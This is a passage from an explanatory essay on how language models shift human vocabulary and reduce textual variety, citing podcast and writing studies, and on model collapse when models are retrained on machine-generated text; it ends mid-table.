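Writing with a model's help can make texts less varied, which is visible only when comparing texts by different people. Doshi and Hauser and Padmakumar and He both found this loss of variety in separate 2024 experiments, although individual stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment earned higher ratings. Even tools that cannot draft whole paragraphs can have such effects. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a 2020 experiment by Arnold and colleagues in which simple predictive text led people to write shorter and more predictable image captions.

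How much variety is lost depends on how people use the model. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, while the light users, who mostly asked for information or advice, wrote essays about as varied as those of people without a model.

Writers whose habits differ most from the model's can lose the most of their own style. According to Liapis and Panagopoulos, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that a model's suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Scientific papers have converged in a comparable way. In 2022, 21% of biomedical papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority contained none of Holzwarth and colleagues' 251 marker words, compared with 8% of papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025, these shares had fallen to 5% and 4%.

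The gap had to narrow somewhat once nearly every paper contained one of the words, and papers may still differ in many other ways. Some authors will also have wanted to sound more like native speakers. But whatever their reasons, a model trained on these papers has fewer examples of a distinctive kind of human English to learn from.

### Why assisted text does not fit the mixture

In the mixture equation, assisted text could count towards either the human or the machine part. Suppose a scientist writes a 5,000-word paper and has a model edit passages totalling 1,000 words, of which it changes 200. The machine share of the paper is 100% if the whole of an edited paper counts as machine text, 20% if only the edited passages count, and 4% if only the changed words count. Studies of the web differ on whether pages that a model has only edited count as machine text.

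Writing with a model's help changes the distribution of text in a different way from adding machine text, so a better rule for counting would not solve the problem. Suppose five people use 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 pronouns per 100 words, and a model uses 4. In one corpus, half of the texts come from the model and the rest from the five people writing alone. In another, all five write with the model, which moves each person's rate halfway towards 4.

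| Corpus | Pronouns per 100 words | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided text only | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Half unaided, half machine text | 4 in half the texts; 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 in the rest | 7 | 14 |
| Assisted text only | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 9 |

The average is the same in the last two corpora, so the equation with λ = 0.5 describes it correctly in both. But the mixture still contains people's full range of pronoun rates, and removing the machine text with a perfect detector would recover that range. In the assisted corpus, the differences between writers have halved, and removing every text that a model touched would leave nothing. Reversing the shift would require knowing how far each writer had moved, which varies from those who ask for advice to those who accept a whole draft.

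The best-fitting λ can also differ between features of the text. If writers delete every em dash that a model adds but leave its sentence structure alone, λ is zero for em dashes and high for sentence structure. Public attention to particular words makes such differences more likely. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that authors now avoid some words known to be typical of models, so a count of those words would underestimate the models' remaining influence.

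Labelling each word by its author would not separate the two sources either, because people's words depend on the text before them. A person who accepts a suggested opening continues from a context c that they might never have written. Their next words may still follow the human distribution H(w | c), but the frequencies of contexts in the corpus differ from those in unaided writing. If a model also shifts the writer's opinions, as in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, even a sentence they write alone can differ from what they would otherwise have written.

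## Whether people's unaided language is changing

A scientist whose abstract contains "delve" may have thought of the word, accepted it from a model or overlooked it while editing. The published text is the same in each case, so it can't be used to tell whether the scientist's own vocabulary has changed. If people's own vocabulary has changed, the human distribution H is changing, and even text they write without a model adds some of the model's patterns to the next corpus.

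Researchers look for such changes in unscripted speech, because people can't paste a model's wording into live conversation. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, warn that even speech can mislead if people read from a script that a model may have written. Conversation also contains few of the formal words that models use unusually often, and it differs from the prose that developers mostly train models on. Conversation can therefore indicate that H is moving, but not how far written language has moved.

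### Podcast speech before and after ChatGPT

The largest study of this kind is *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues. They first found a rise in model-favoured words in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but academics often speak from a script or notes. They then collected podcasts published since 2017 and kept the 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) in which at least two people took turns and the speech sounded spontaneous. A program trained on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and similar features judged whether the speech was spontaneous.

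The researchers transcribed every episode with the same software because they had noticed a sudden rise of "um" in YouTube's own transcripts starting in May 2020. The rise probably came from a change in YouTube's software rather than a change in how people spoke.

To find out which words the models favour, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo revise scientific abstracts and compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after. "Delve" came out at or near the top. They then estimated how often podcast speakers would have used each word if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Their method, the synthetic control, builds this estimate from other words. For "delve", it works as follows:

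1. The researchers excluded words that ChatGPT might also have affected. These were the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve" and the half of the vocabulary whose use the models changed most.
2. From the remaining words, they chose the 100 whose use had most closely tracked that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release.
3. They gave these words weights, none of them negative and all adding up to one, so that the weighted average matched the earlier use of "delve" as closely as possible.
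4. They applied the same weights to the months after the release. The gap between this prediction and the actual use of "delve" is the estimated effect.

Suppose "delve" appeared in 2% of episodes before the release, one control word in 1% and another in 4%. Weighting the control words by two-thirds and one-third gives the same 2%. If they later appear in 1.2% and 4.2% of episodes, the prediction for "delve" is 2.2%. An actual figure of 3% would be 36% above the prediction. In the study, the weights had to fit six years of monthly values, which is much less likely to happen by chance than fitting one value.

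In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44% above the prediction between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Yakura and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the 100 control words as if it were the favoured word. "Delve" departed further from its prediction than any control word did, relative to how well each prediction had fitted before the release. Ranking first out of 101 words gives p = 0.01.

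| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | "Delve" from November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above prediction | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample from all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

The rise was largest where speakers were most likely to have read model text. Sports podcasts showed a fall of 7% over the earlier period.

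The researchers then extended the analysis to 3,535 words. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 rose relative to their predictions after the release (13 clearly) and 8 fell (2 clearly). On average, use of these 36 words grew about 7% a year faster than before, or about 11% over 18 months, compared with about 1% a year for the whole vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues also report that the typical word in this group peaked at about 50% above its prediction, but a peak overstates the usual effect.

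These shifts are small compared with the models' preferences. When GPT-3.5 revised preprint abstracts, it multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380. Even if its preference were ten times weaker in conversation, a 44% rise in speakers' use of the word would close only about 1% of the gap between their old rate and the model's. The feedback strength b for this word would then have been roughly 0.01 over the period, although people who respond gradually may still have been changing their usage when it ended.

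### Twenty words in seventeen podcasts

Anderson and colleagues collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology, with the same number of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022. The podcasts contained 20 of the 34 words that earlier studies had identified as typical of language models and increasingly common in written text.

| Word | Uses per million words, mostly 2019–2021 | Uses per million words, 2023–2025 | Change | Significant at the 5% level |
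|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | +141% | Yes |
| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | +140% | Yes |
| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | +47% | No |
| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | +37% | Yes |
| realm | 22.3 | 18.3 | −18% | Yes |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | −25% | Yes |

The change for "delve" is almost the same as in the larger study, but it is not statistically significant because the word is rare in speech, with about 32 uses in the earlier episodes and 50 in the later ones. The declines in the use of "realm" and "crucial" are harder to reconcile with a general drift towards the models' vocabulary, since models are known for overusing both words.

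Anderson and colleagues averaged the natural logarithm of the ratio of later to earlier use across the 20 words, giving the rarest words less weight. The average was 0.210, a rise of about 23% (e^0.210 ≈ 1.23). For 87 synonyms of the target words, such as "explore" and "examine", the average was 0.033, a rise of about 3% that could easily be chance.

The 23% is probably too high. The word frequencies listed in the paper produce an average of 0.210 only when one compares raw counts, and the later episodes contain about 6% more words. Correcting for this lowers the target words' rise to about 16% and turns the synonyms' 3% rise into a fall of about 3%. The error affects both groups equally, so the target words still rose by about 19% relative to their synonyms.

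An average over words also gives "surpass" more than half the weight of "significant", although people say "significant" more than ten times as often. Combined use of the 20 words rose only 4%, from 214 to 223 per million, because people used several of the more common ones less. By this measure, models have so far noticeably changed how often people say a few rare words but have hardly affected most of spoken English.

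The mix of speakers changed as well. Although each podcast contributed equal numbers of episodes, the *Lex Fridman Podcast* grew from 21% of the words to 31% because its episodes became longer. Some of the change may therefore reflect one host and his guests. The significance test also treats every use of a word as independent evidence, so a guest who says "align" thirty times counts thirty times. Yakura and colleagues avoid this by counting how many episodes contain a word rather than how often it is used.

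### What else could explain the rise

Scripted episodes could explain some of the rise in "delve". The program that judged spontaneity was about 90% accurate on episodes that people had rated. If a tenth of the episodes it kept were scripted, "delve" would have to appear in 5.4 times as many of those scripted episodes as before to account for the whole 44% rise. This is conceivable, given that "delves" appeared in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as expected in 2024. However, the rise hardly changed when Yakura and colleagues removed the channels that used the word most, so a few scripted shows are unlikely to be the cause. Anderson and colleagues listened to a sample episode of each podcast to check that it was unscripted, but their data still include advertisements and prepared questions.

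Anderson and colleagues say that many of the words models overuse may already have been coming into fashion. Their comparison of two periods cannot distinguish a steady trend from a sudden change. The midpoints of the periods are roughly four years apart, and a word whose use grew by 5% a year would become about 22% more common in that time. Anderson and colleagues therefore leave open whether models caused the rise.

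The synthetic control deals with trends much better, because the control words have to follow the same path as the favoured words for six years. Yakura and colleagues also applied the check that Ibrahim and Zaki had used on Reddit, repeating the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared at earlier dates. For 28 such dates, the average change among the most favoured words was close to zero. It rose to about 8% a year at the true date and peaked at 10% in September 2023. A fashion that began by chance in late 2022 could produce the same pattern, but only if it involved the words that GPT models favour.

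A change of topic is a bigger problem, because ChatGPT's release also changed what people talked about. Hosts who discuss aligning AI systems with human values will say "align", and hosts who wonder when machines will overtake people may say "surpass". Looking at earlier dates can't rule out the effect of a topic that arrived with ChatGPT. Leaving out "align" lowers Anderson and colleagues' average, adjusted for corpus size, only from about 16% to 15%, but other words could also be linked to AI as a topic. Yakura and colleagues found that "prompt" and technical terms such as "gpu" rose with interest in AI, but argue that "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" have no such link.

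The later fall of "delve" supports them, since people did not stop talking about AI in 2024. A related distortion is still possible, because by then many people had heard that ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often, and an episode in which the hosts joke about the word counts as one that uses it.

How a study selects its words can also bias its result. Anderson and colleagues started from words that had already become more common in writing since 2022, so their list will include words that were rising for any reason, including ordinary fashion. Yakura and colleagues avoided this bias by ranking words according to how models edited text, without looking at how people used them afterwards.

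ChatGPT may also have affected the control words. If so, the method measures only how much more the favoured words changed than the control words did, which still shows the direction of the models' influence but could misstate its size. The influence also seems limited to the words that models favour. Words that the models avoid did not become less common in speech, although they should have if people were adopting the models' whole vocabulary. People may copy words they encounter without noticing the ones that are missing.

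The podcast data make it likely that ChatGPT changed how some people speak. But the data come from hosts and guests of English-language podcasts, who are an unusual group, and the estimates for favoured words as a whole cover only the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release. People have since spread their use across models from more companies, which makes later changes harder to attribute to any one model.

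### Learning words from a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether contact with a chatbot can change the words people choose. They had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant picked it out and then described it aloud. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix". They randomly chose which word each participant would encounter, so people's existing habits cannot explain a difference in word choice.

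During the game, participants used the chatbot's word in 61% of cases and the alternative in 17%. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and still used its word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. When they later had to choose between the two words for a picture, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

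This is strong evidence that people keep using a chatbot's words in later speech, at least for a few minutes, but weaker evidence that their vocabulary changes. The participants already knew all the words and had just encountered each one four times. The researchers also asked them to describe the new pictures for a future player of the same game, which gave them some reason to keep using its terms. People adapt to human partners to a similar degree, so the effect is not specific to chatbots.

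Chatbots are distinctive because so many people talk to the same one. When friends copy each other's words, the effects partly cancel out across a population, but a model with millions of users pushes them all in the same direction. Yakura and colleagues simulated a social network in which speakers copy their contacts. A source that never changed its word spread it much further when it had many connections than when it was an ordinary member, and the word reached people who had no contact with the source. If the same happens outside the simulation, people who have never used a chatbot can't serve as an unaffected comparison group.

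### After the help has stopped

Longer-lasting effects have received much less attention. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students through a week of creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick or inventing features for a product. Of these students, 31 used ChatGPT every day except the first and last, and the other 30 worked without it all week. Thirty days after the experiment, all the students were asked to list unusual uses for a sponge without ChatGPT.

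The students who had used ChatGPT produced better ideas while they had it, but most of that advantage disappeared as soon as they worked alone. Their ideas, however, remained more alike than those of the other students. The study measured this similarity by comparing embeddings of the answers, with higher scores for more similar answers. The groups started at almost the same level, with 0.35 for the future ChatGPT users and 0.36 for the others. At the 30-day follow-up, the former users scored 0.39 and the others 0.33.

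A difference of 0.06 on a single object is modest, and the sample is small. Thirty people form 435 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent because one person with odd ideas affects 29 of them. The follow-up was a survey, so it is harder to rule out that some students used a chatbot anyway. The study also measured ideas more than vocabulary, so it provides little evidence about whether a speaker will keep using words like "meticulous".

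The evidence is firmer that people's work becomes more alike while they are using AI. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant effect. If even part of this effect persists after people stop using AI, the texts they write alone will be less varied than they would have been, and no detector could identify the influence because the texts really were written without AI.

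### Where the favoured words come from

Models push people towards particular words only where P differs from H. For style words, much of that difference seems to arise in preference training. Juzek and Ward's comparison of two Llama models suggests this, and Anderson and colleagues cite similar arguments about style. Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace models' heavy use of bold type to training on human feedback, and Wu and Aji (2025) observed that people tend to prefer polished answers with little substance to less polished answers with more substance.

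If this account is right, raters slightly preferred the words that podcast speakers later picked up, training amplified that preference, and the models spread the words to millions of people. But nobody has traced every word in the podcast studies back to raters' preferences.

The account also has to fit the fact that some words were rising before ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues suggest that raters may have rewarded words that were already becoming popular, so that models amplified an existing change. The rise of "delve" would then have begun with people, and models would explain how fast and how widely it spread.

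Developers can also remove such a habit, intentionally or not. When GPT-3.5 revised preprint abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. That factor fell to 100 with GPT-4 Turbo, 40 with GPT-4o, and 0.7 with GPT-5, which means that revision by GPT-5 makes the word less likely. A training choice at one company can therefore reverse the direction in which its models push users' language.

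### Avoiding words that sound like a model

People react to the models' reputation as well as to their output. The University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished* (2025) summarises a study of 4,820 student reports, totalling 17 million words, submitted over ten years. Words associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "intricate", rose sharply until 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Anderson and colleagues found that "delve" also declined in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025.

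The Warwick researchers suggest that students may have learned to avoid words that could arouse suspicion. Students may instead have kept using models but edited the output more carefully, or they may have changed nothing while newer models produced fewer of these words. The student reports are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because up to 88% of students in a survey of British universities said they used ChatGPT for assessed work.

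Speech narrows the possible explanations for a word's decline, because neither a newer model nor careful editing can remove a word from what someone says aloud. In podcasts, the use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped below the predicted level. If speakers had simply stopped hearing the word from models, its use should have returned to its old level, so the further drop suggests that some people now avoid it. In the sample from all categories, speakers had never clearly adopted "delve", yet by early 2026 they were using it 35% less than predicted. That estimate is only just significant (p = 0.05), and a prediction becomes less reliable more than three years after the period it was fitted to.

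Avoiding words that models overuse does not return people to the language they would have used without models. Speakers first used "delve" more, as models did, and later used it less than they had originally, while successive GPT models went from overusing the word to using it slightly less than people do. The feedback strength of about 0.01 estimated from the rise would not have predicted so large a fall. A developer estimating how often people would say "delve" without models would get too high a figure from podcast transcripts collected in 2024 and too low a figure from those collected in 2026.

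Whether people avoid a word also depends on its reputation. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" never became as notorious as "delve", and their use in science and technology podcasts has stayed above the level predicted for a world without ChatGPT. In the picture game, 97% of participants did not notice the chatbot's choice of words. People are unlikely to resist a habit they do not know they have, so the most famous examples of model vocabulary may disappear first.

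## What happens when models are retrained on model text

Models could drift away from human language even if people never changed how they speak or write. To isolate this effect, suppose that human language stays fixed and only the mix of human and machine text in the training corpus varies. Retraining can then cause what researchers call model collapse, in which models first lose rare content and may later also lose quality.

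A model that matched H exactly would do no harm. But every corpus is a finite sample, so even a perfect training method produces a model that differs slightly from H. If that model generates the next corpus, the model trained on it inherits those errors and adds new ones.

### Why rare content disappears first

If an item, such as a word or a fact, has probability p, a corpus of n independent draws lacks it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from 37% of corpora of 1,000 draws. A model that reproduces the frequencies of a corpus that lacks the item gives it a probability of zero, so the item cannot return if this model writes the entire next corpus.

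Items that survive the first round can still be lost in later ones. In a corpus of 1,000 draws, an item expected to appear ten times may appear only four times, and the next model then learns a frequency of 4 in 1,000. The table gives approximate probabilities of loss when every corpus has 1,000 draws and each model generates the whole corpus for the next.

| Probability in human text | Expected appearances in the first corpus | Lost after one round | Lost after ten rounds |
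|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.004% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

Sampling does not favour any item, so each item's average frequency over many possible runs stays the same. In any one run, most rare items vanish and a few become more common by chance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this process ends only when a single item remains. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its probability in the original text. Population geneticists use the same mathematics to describe how gene variants die out by chance.

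Total collapse would take an extremely long time with a large corpus. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the expected number of retraining rounds is proportional to the corpus size n times the entropy of the original distribution. With an estimated quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed the onset of total collapse.

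Rare items disappear much earlier than that. Their survival depends mainly on the expected number of appearances, n × p, and many names and facts appear only a few times even in a huge corpus. A neural network never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so its losses are less clear-cut than those in the table. But if a fact is missing from the corpus, the model may assign it no higher probability than a plausible invention.

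### A bell curve that narrows

The same thing happens to continuous quantities. Suppose a developer models sentence length with a normal distribution. In each round, the developer draws n values from the current distribution, calculates their mean and variance, and uses them to define the next distribution.

With the standard unbiased formula, the calculated variance equals the curve's variance on average. But each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and repeated multiplication shrinks it. If the factor is 1.5 in one round and 0.5 in the next, its average is one, but the variance ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting value. For n = 100, the variance in a typical run falls by about 1% per round and halves in about 68 rounds. For n = 10, it halves in about six. Unusually long and short sentences become rarer with each round.

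Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance falls to zero with probability one if the sample size stays fixed. They also prove that the average squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean, which moves a little at random in each round, and not from the shrinking variance.

The growing average is a poor guide to a typical run, because the mean moves in smaller steps as the curve narrows. In most runs the mean settles within a few original standard deviations of its true value. Most of the average comes from a few runs in which the variance first becomes very large. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what is likely in a single run, since a developer trains only one sequence of models. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*,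 proves that for both bell curves and linear regression, collapse occurs in almost every run unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the earlier data.

### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the distinction between early collapse, when a model loses rare content, and late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original. They attribute both to errors from three sources, which can build up over the rounds:

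- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples and disappears as samples grow without limit. They consider it the primary source.
- Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution. For example, a single bell curve cannot reproduce data with two separate peaks, however many data there are.
- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

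The researchers tested the effect on OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model. They first fine-tuned the pretrained model, meaning they trained it further, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. For each 64-token block of the articles, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset and repeated the cycle for about nine rounds.

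They measured quality by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles.

When the researchers kept no original data, later models did worse. The paper gives the change as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or an increase of 20 to 28 points. A rise from 20 conflicts with the starting value of 34, and an increase of 20 to 28 points conflicts with Schaeffer and colleagues' description of the charts in the 2023 preprint. They describe perplexity as rising, falling somewhat and settling 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Whichever account is right, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did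 before fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, they found "only minor degradation", but the text gives no figure for it.

The generated text deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with loosely related sentences about architecture. The model from round nine listed black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. Penalising repetition did not help and doubled the perplexity compared with the original set-up. Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model assigned very high probability, but they also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced.

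Some of this narrowing probably comes from the researchers' use of beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling words from the model's probabilities. This removes unlikely wording in addition to what a finite sample misses by chance.

### Replacing earlier data or keeping them

In the experiment with no original data, each new dataset replaced the previous one. Developers can instead add new text to what they already have. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), first in small language models and then mathematically.

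The mathematics uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d features. In round one, the developer fits the weights to n real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². The fitted model then produces answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the developer fits the next model to these. After the first round, the expected squared error is

E = σ²d / (n − d − 1).

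If synthetic data replace the earlier data, every round adds the same amount, so the error after t rounds is t × E. If the developer keeps everything, the error is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds 1.645 × E, however many rounds follow. The noise from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Later models reproduce it in their own output, so it keeps that weight, and the squared error depends on the square of the weight.

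Keeping earlier data also makes the dataset larger. To separate the effect of size from the effect of keeping earlier data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which the latest model generates all of an equally large dataset.

| Round | Replace, same size | Replace, growing dataset | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
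| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The values are multiples of E. A dataset that grows in proportion to the number of rounds slows the increase but does not stop it. If a developer discards earlier data, the sample has to grow faster than linearly. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) consider such growth too expensive to sustain. They propose a filter that selects which synthetic data to keep, but they demonstrate it on simple statistical distributions rather than on text.

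When the developer keeps all the data, human data enter only in the first round, so their share of the dataset falls to 1/t by round t. The error stays bounded even as this share approaches zero, but it never returns to its first-round level.

For the language experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained new models from scratch in every round on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. The table gives the average loss on held-out stories.

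| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data kept | Round 4, data replaced | Round 10, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, at low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | Not tested |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

Replacing the earlier data with synthetic stories raised the loss in every model, and keeping the earlier data alongside them lowered it slightly. Training on a larger dataset also meant more training steps, so the lower loss does not show that synthetic stories improve a model. Dataset size does not explain the advantage over replacement, because GPT-2's loss still rose to 2.18 by round four when it trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate.

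Temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely words when it generates text. At a temperature of 1, the model draws words according to its own probabilities, and at 0.3 it chooses the likely ones much more often. When model text replaced the earlier data in each round, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the loss after ten rounds from 2.91 to 9.85, and the perplexity from 18 to about 19,000. How a model generates its text can therefore matter more than the sampling errors in the mathematical examples. Keeping the earlier data prevented this damage at both temperatures, at least over the first four rounds.

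Keeping data worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than when the data was replaced, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. When the data was replaced, the models eventually produced a single type of face.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues had already shown, in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), that the loop remains stable if the first model approximates the real distribution well enough and a sufficient fraction of each round's training data is real. The same real data can be reused each round, so developers would not need to collect new text. But the proof assumes that each model starts training from its predecessor's parameters. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, no developer of a leading model is known to have trained that way.

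### Fresh human text in every round

In practice, developers also collect new text from people. Hardt includes this text in the analysis and proves two results about language models, both assuming unlimited samples.

His first result covers developers who train only on the newest data, of which a fraction λ comes from the latest model and the rest from people. Subtracting H from both sides of the mixture equation shows that each round multiplies the model's distance from H by λ. After t rounds,

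Pₜ − H = λᵗ (P₀ − H).

With λ = 0.9, about 35% of the original distance remains after ten rounds (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With λ = 0.24, which is about the share of crawlable pages that contained machine text in August 2026, 1.4% would remain after three rounds.

The human share may even shrink over time, as long as the shares of all rounds add up to infinity. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the distance is multiplied by 1/2, then 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and falls to zero. If the share shrinks faster, from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the distance approaches half its original value.

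The second result covers developers who keep all earlier data and add new human and machine text in each round. The fraction of the distance that survives a round is then

1 − (fresh human text) / (total text after the addition).

Each addition is a smaller part of the growing total, so the correction slows. If the size and composition of the additions stay constant, the distance falls roughly in proportion to t^(−(1 − λ)), where λ is the machine-generated share of each addition. With λ = 0.9, this is t^(−0.1), so halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

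The next table assumes that the original corpus is as large as one round's addition.

| Rounds | Newest data only, 10% human | Everything kept, 10% of additions human | Everything kept, 50% of additions human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% | 34% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 66% | 11% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 52% | 4% |

Keeping old data slows recovery in these calculations but prevents collapse in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' work. The results are compatible because the old data differ. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' set-up, people supply text only in the first round, so discarding the old data discards all human text. In Hardt's, people supply new text in every round, and the old data preserve the errors of earlier models.

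A developer would therefore ideally keep old human text and discard old machine text, which requires telling them apart. Hardt's results also leave out sampling error. Even with λ = 1, his equation leaves the model unchanged, but a model trained on finite samples of its own output would gradually lose rare items.

### Adding sampling error to Hardt's equation

A simple calculation combines the two approaches. Suppose that each model copies the word frequencies of a corpus of n draws, of which a share λ comes from the previous model. Sampling adds roughly the same squared error to the frequency of a word in each round. Mixing in human text multiplies the squared error from the previous round by λ². The total therefore settles at about

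1 / (1 − λ²)

times the squared error of a single sample of human text.

| Machine share λ | Eventual squared error, compared with a single human sample |
|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1.06 times |
| 0.50 | 1.33 times |
| 0.90 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 50 times |
| 1.00 | No stable level |

Any constant share of fresh human text keeps errors from accumulating, and the extra error is small for moderate values of λ. If λ = 1, there is no fresh human text and the errors add up with each round, as they do in the regression with replacement.

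Fresh human text can also bring back lost items, but this may take many rounds. With λ = 0.9 and 1,000 draws per round, people contribute 100 draws. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears among them in about 10% of rounds, so once lost it takes about ten rounds on average to return. Larger corpora shorten the wait, but content that appears only a few times in all human writing is still at risk of being lost.

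### Differences that more data cannot remove

Sampling error shrinks as corpora grow, but a systematic difference between machine and human text does not. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study this problem in a regression where synthetic answers follow slightly different weights from real ones. With very large datasets, the remaining squared error is approximately

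λ² × the average squared difference between real and synthetic answers.

The best fit to the mixture lies a fraction λ of the way from the real weights to the synthetic ones, so the squared error includes a term proportional to λ². Collecting more of the same mixture does not reduce this term. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that larger datasets eventually stop improving the model.

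When λ is small, this limit matters only for very large datasets. With λ = 0.01, the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of the squared difference. If the squared difference and the noise variance are both 1 and the model has 1,000 features, the ordinary sampling error doesn't fall to that level until the dataset reaches ten million examples. With λ = 0.24, the remaining error is 576 times as large, and the sampling error falls below it after about 17,000 examples.

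Hardt's first result contains the same factor, since multiplying a distance by λ multiplies its square by λ². But in Hardt's loop, the next synthetic text comes from the latest model, which is closer to H than its predecessor, while Dohmatob and colleagues' synthetic source never changes. The web has elements of both, because new models add text while pages that GPT-3.5 wrote in 2023 stay online. Hardt's equation also leaves out preference training, which makes each deployed model differ in new ways from the text it learned from.

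Dohmatob and colleagues also find that poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more, because larger models fit the wrong patterns more closely. This can reverse once the number of parameters exceeds roughly the number of training examples, but even very large models do not eliminate the error.

*A Tale of Tails* (2024), an earlier paper by Dohmatob, Feng and other colleagues, examined synthetic data that lack rare content. Developers usually plan training with scaling laws, which predict how much the loss will fall as data and models grow. When rare content is missing, adding data can improve a model less than these laws predict. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues' summary, enough real data can solve the problem, but no amount of purely synthetic data restores the original scaling law.

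### Narrowing that average loss does not reveal

A model's average loss can look good while its output narrows. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) retrained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for ten rounds on wikitext2 and tracked its perplexity and entropy. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens on a fixed set of examples.

| Round | Perplexity, no real data | Entropy, no real data | Perplexity, 10% real data | Entropy, 10% real data |
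|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 2.64 | 32.9 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 50.1 | 1.25 | 33.8 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 208.0 | 0.78 | 29.7 | 2.21 |

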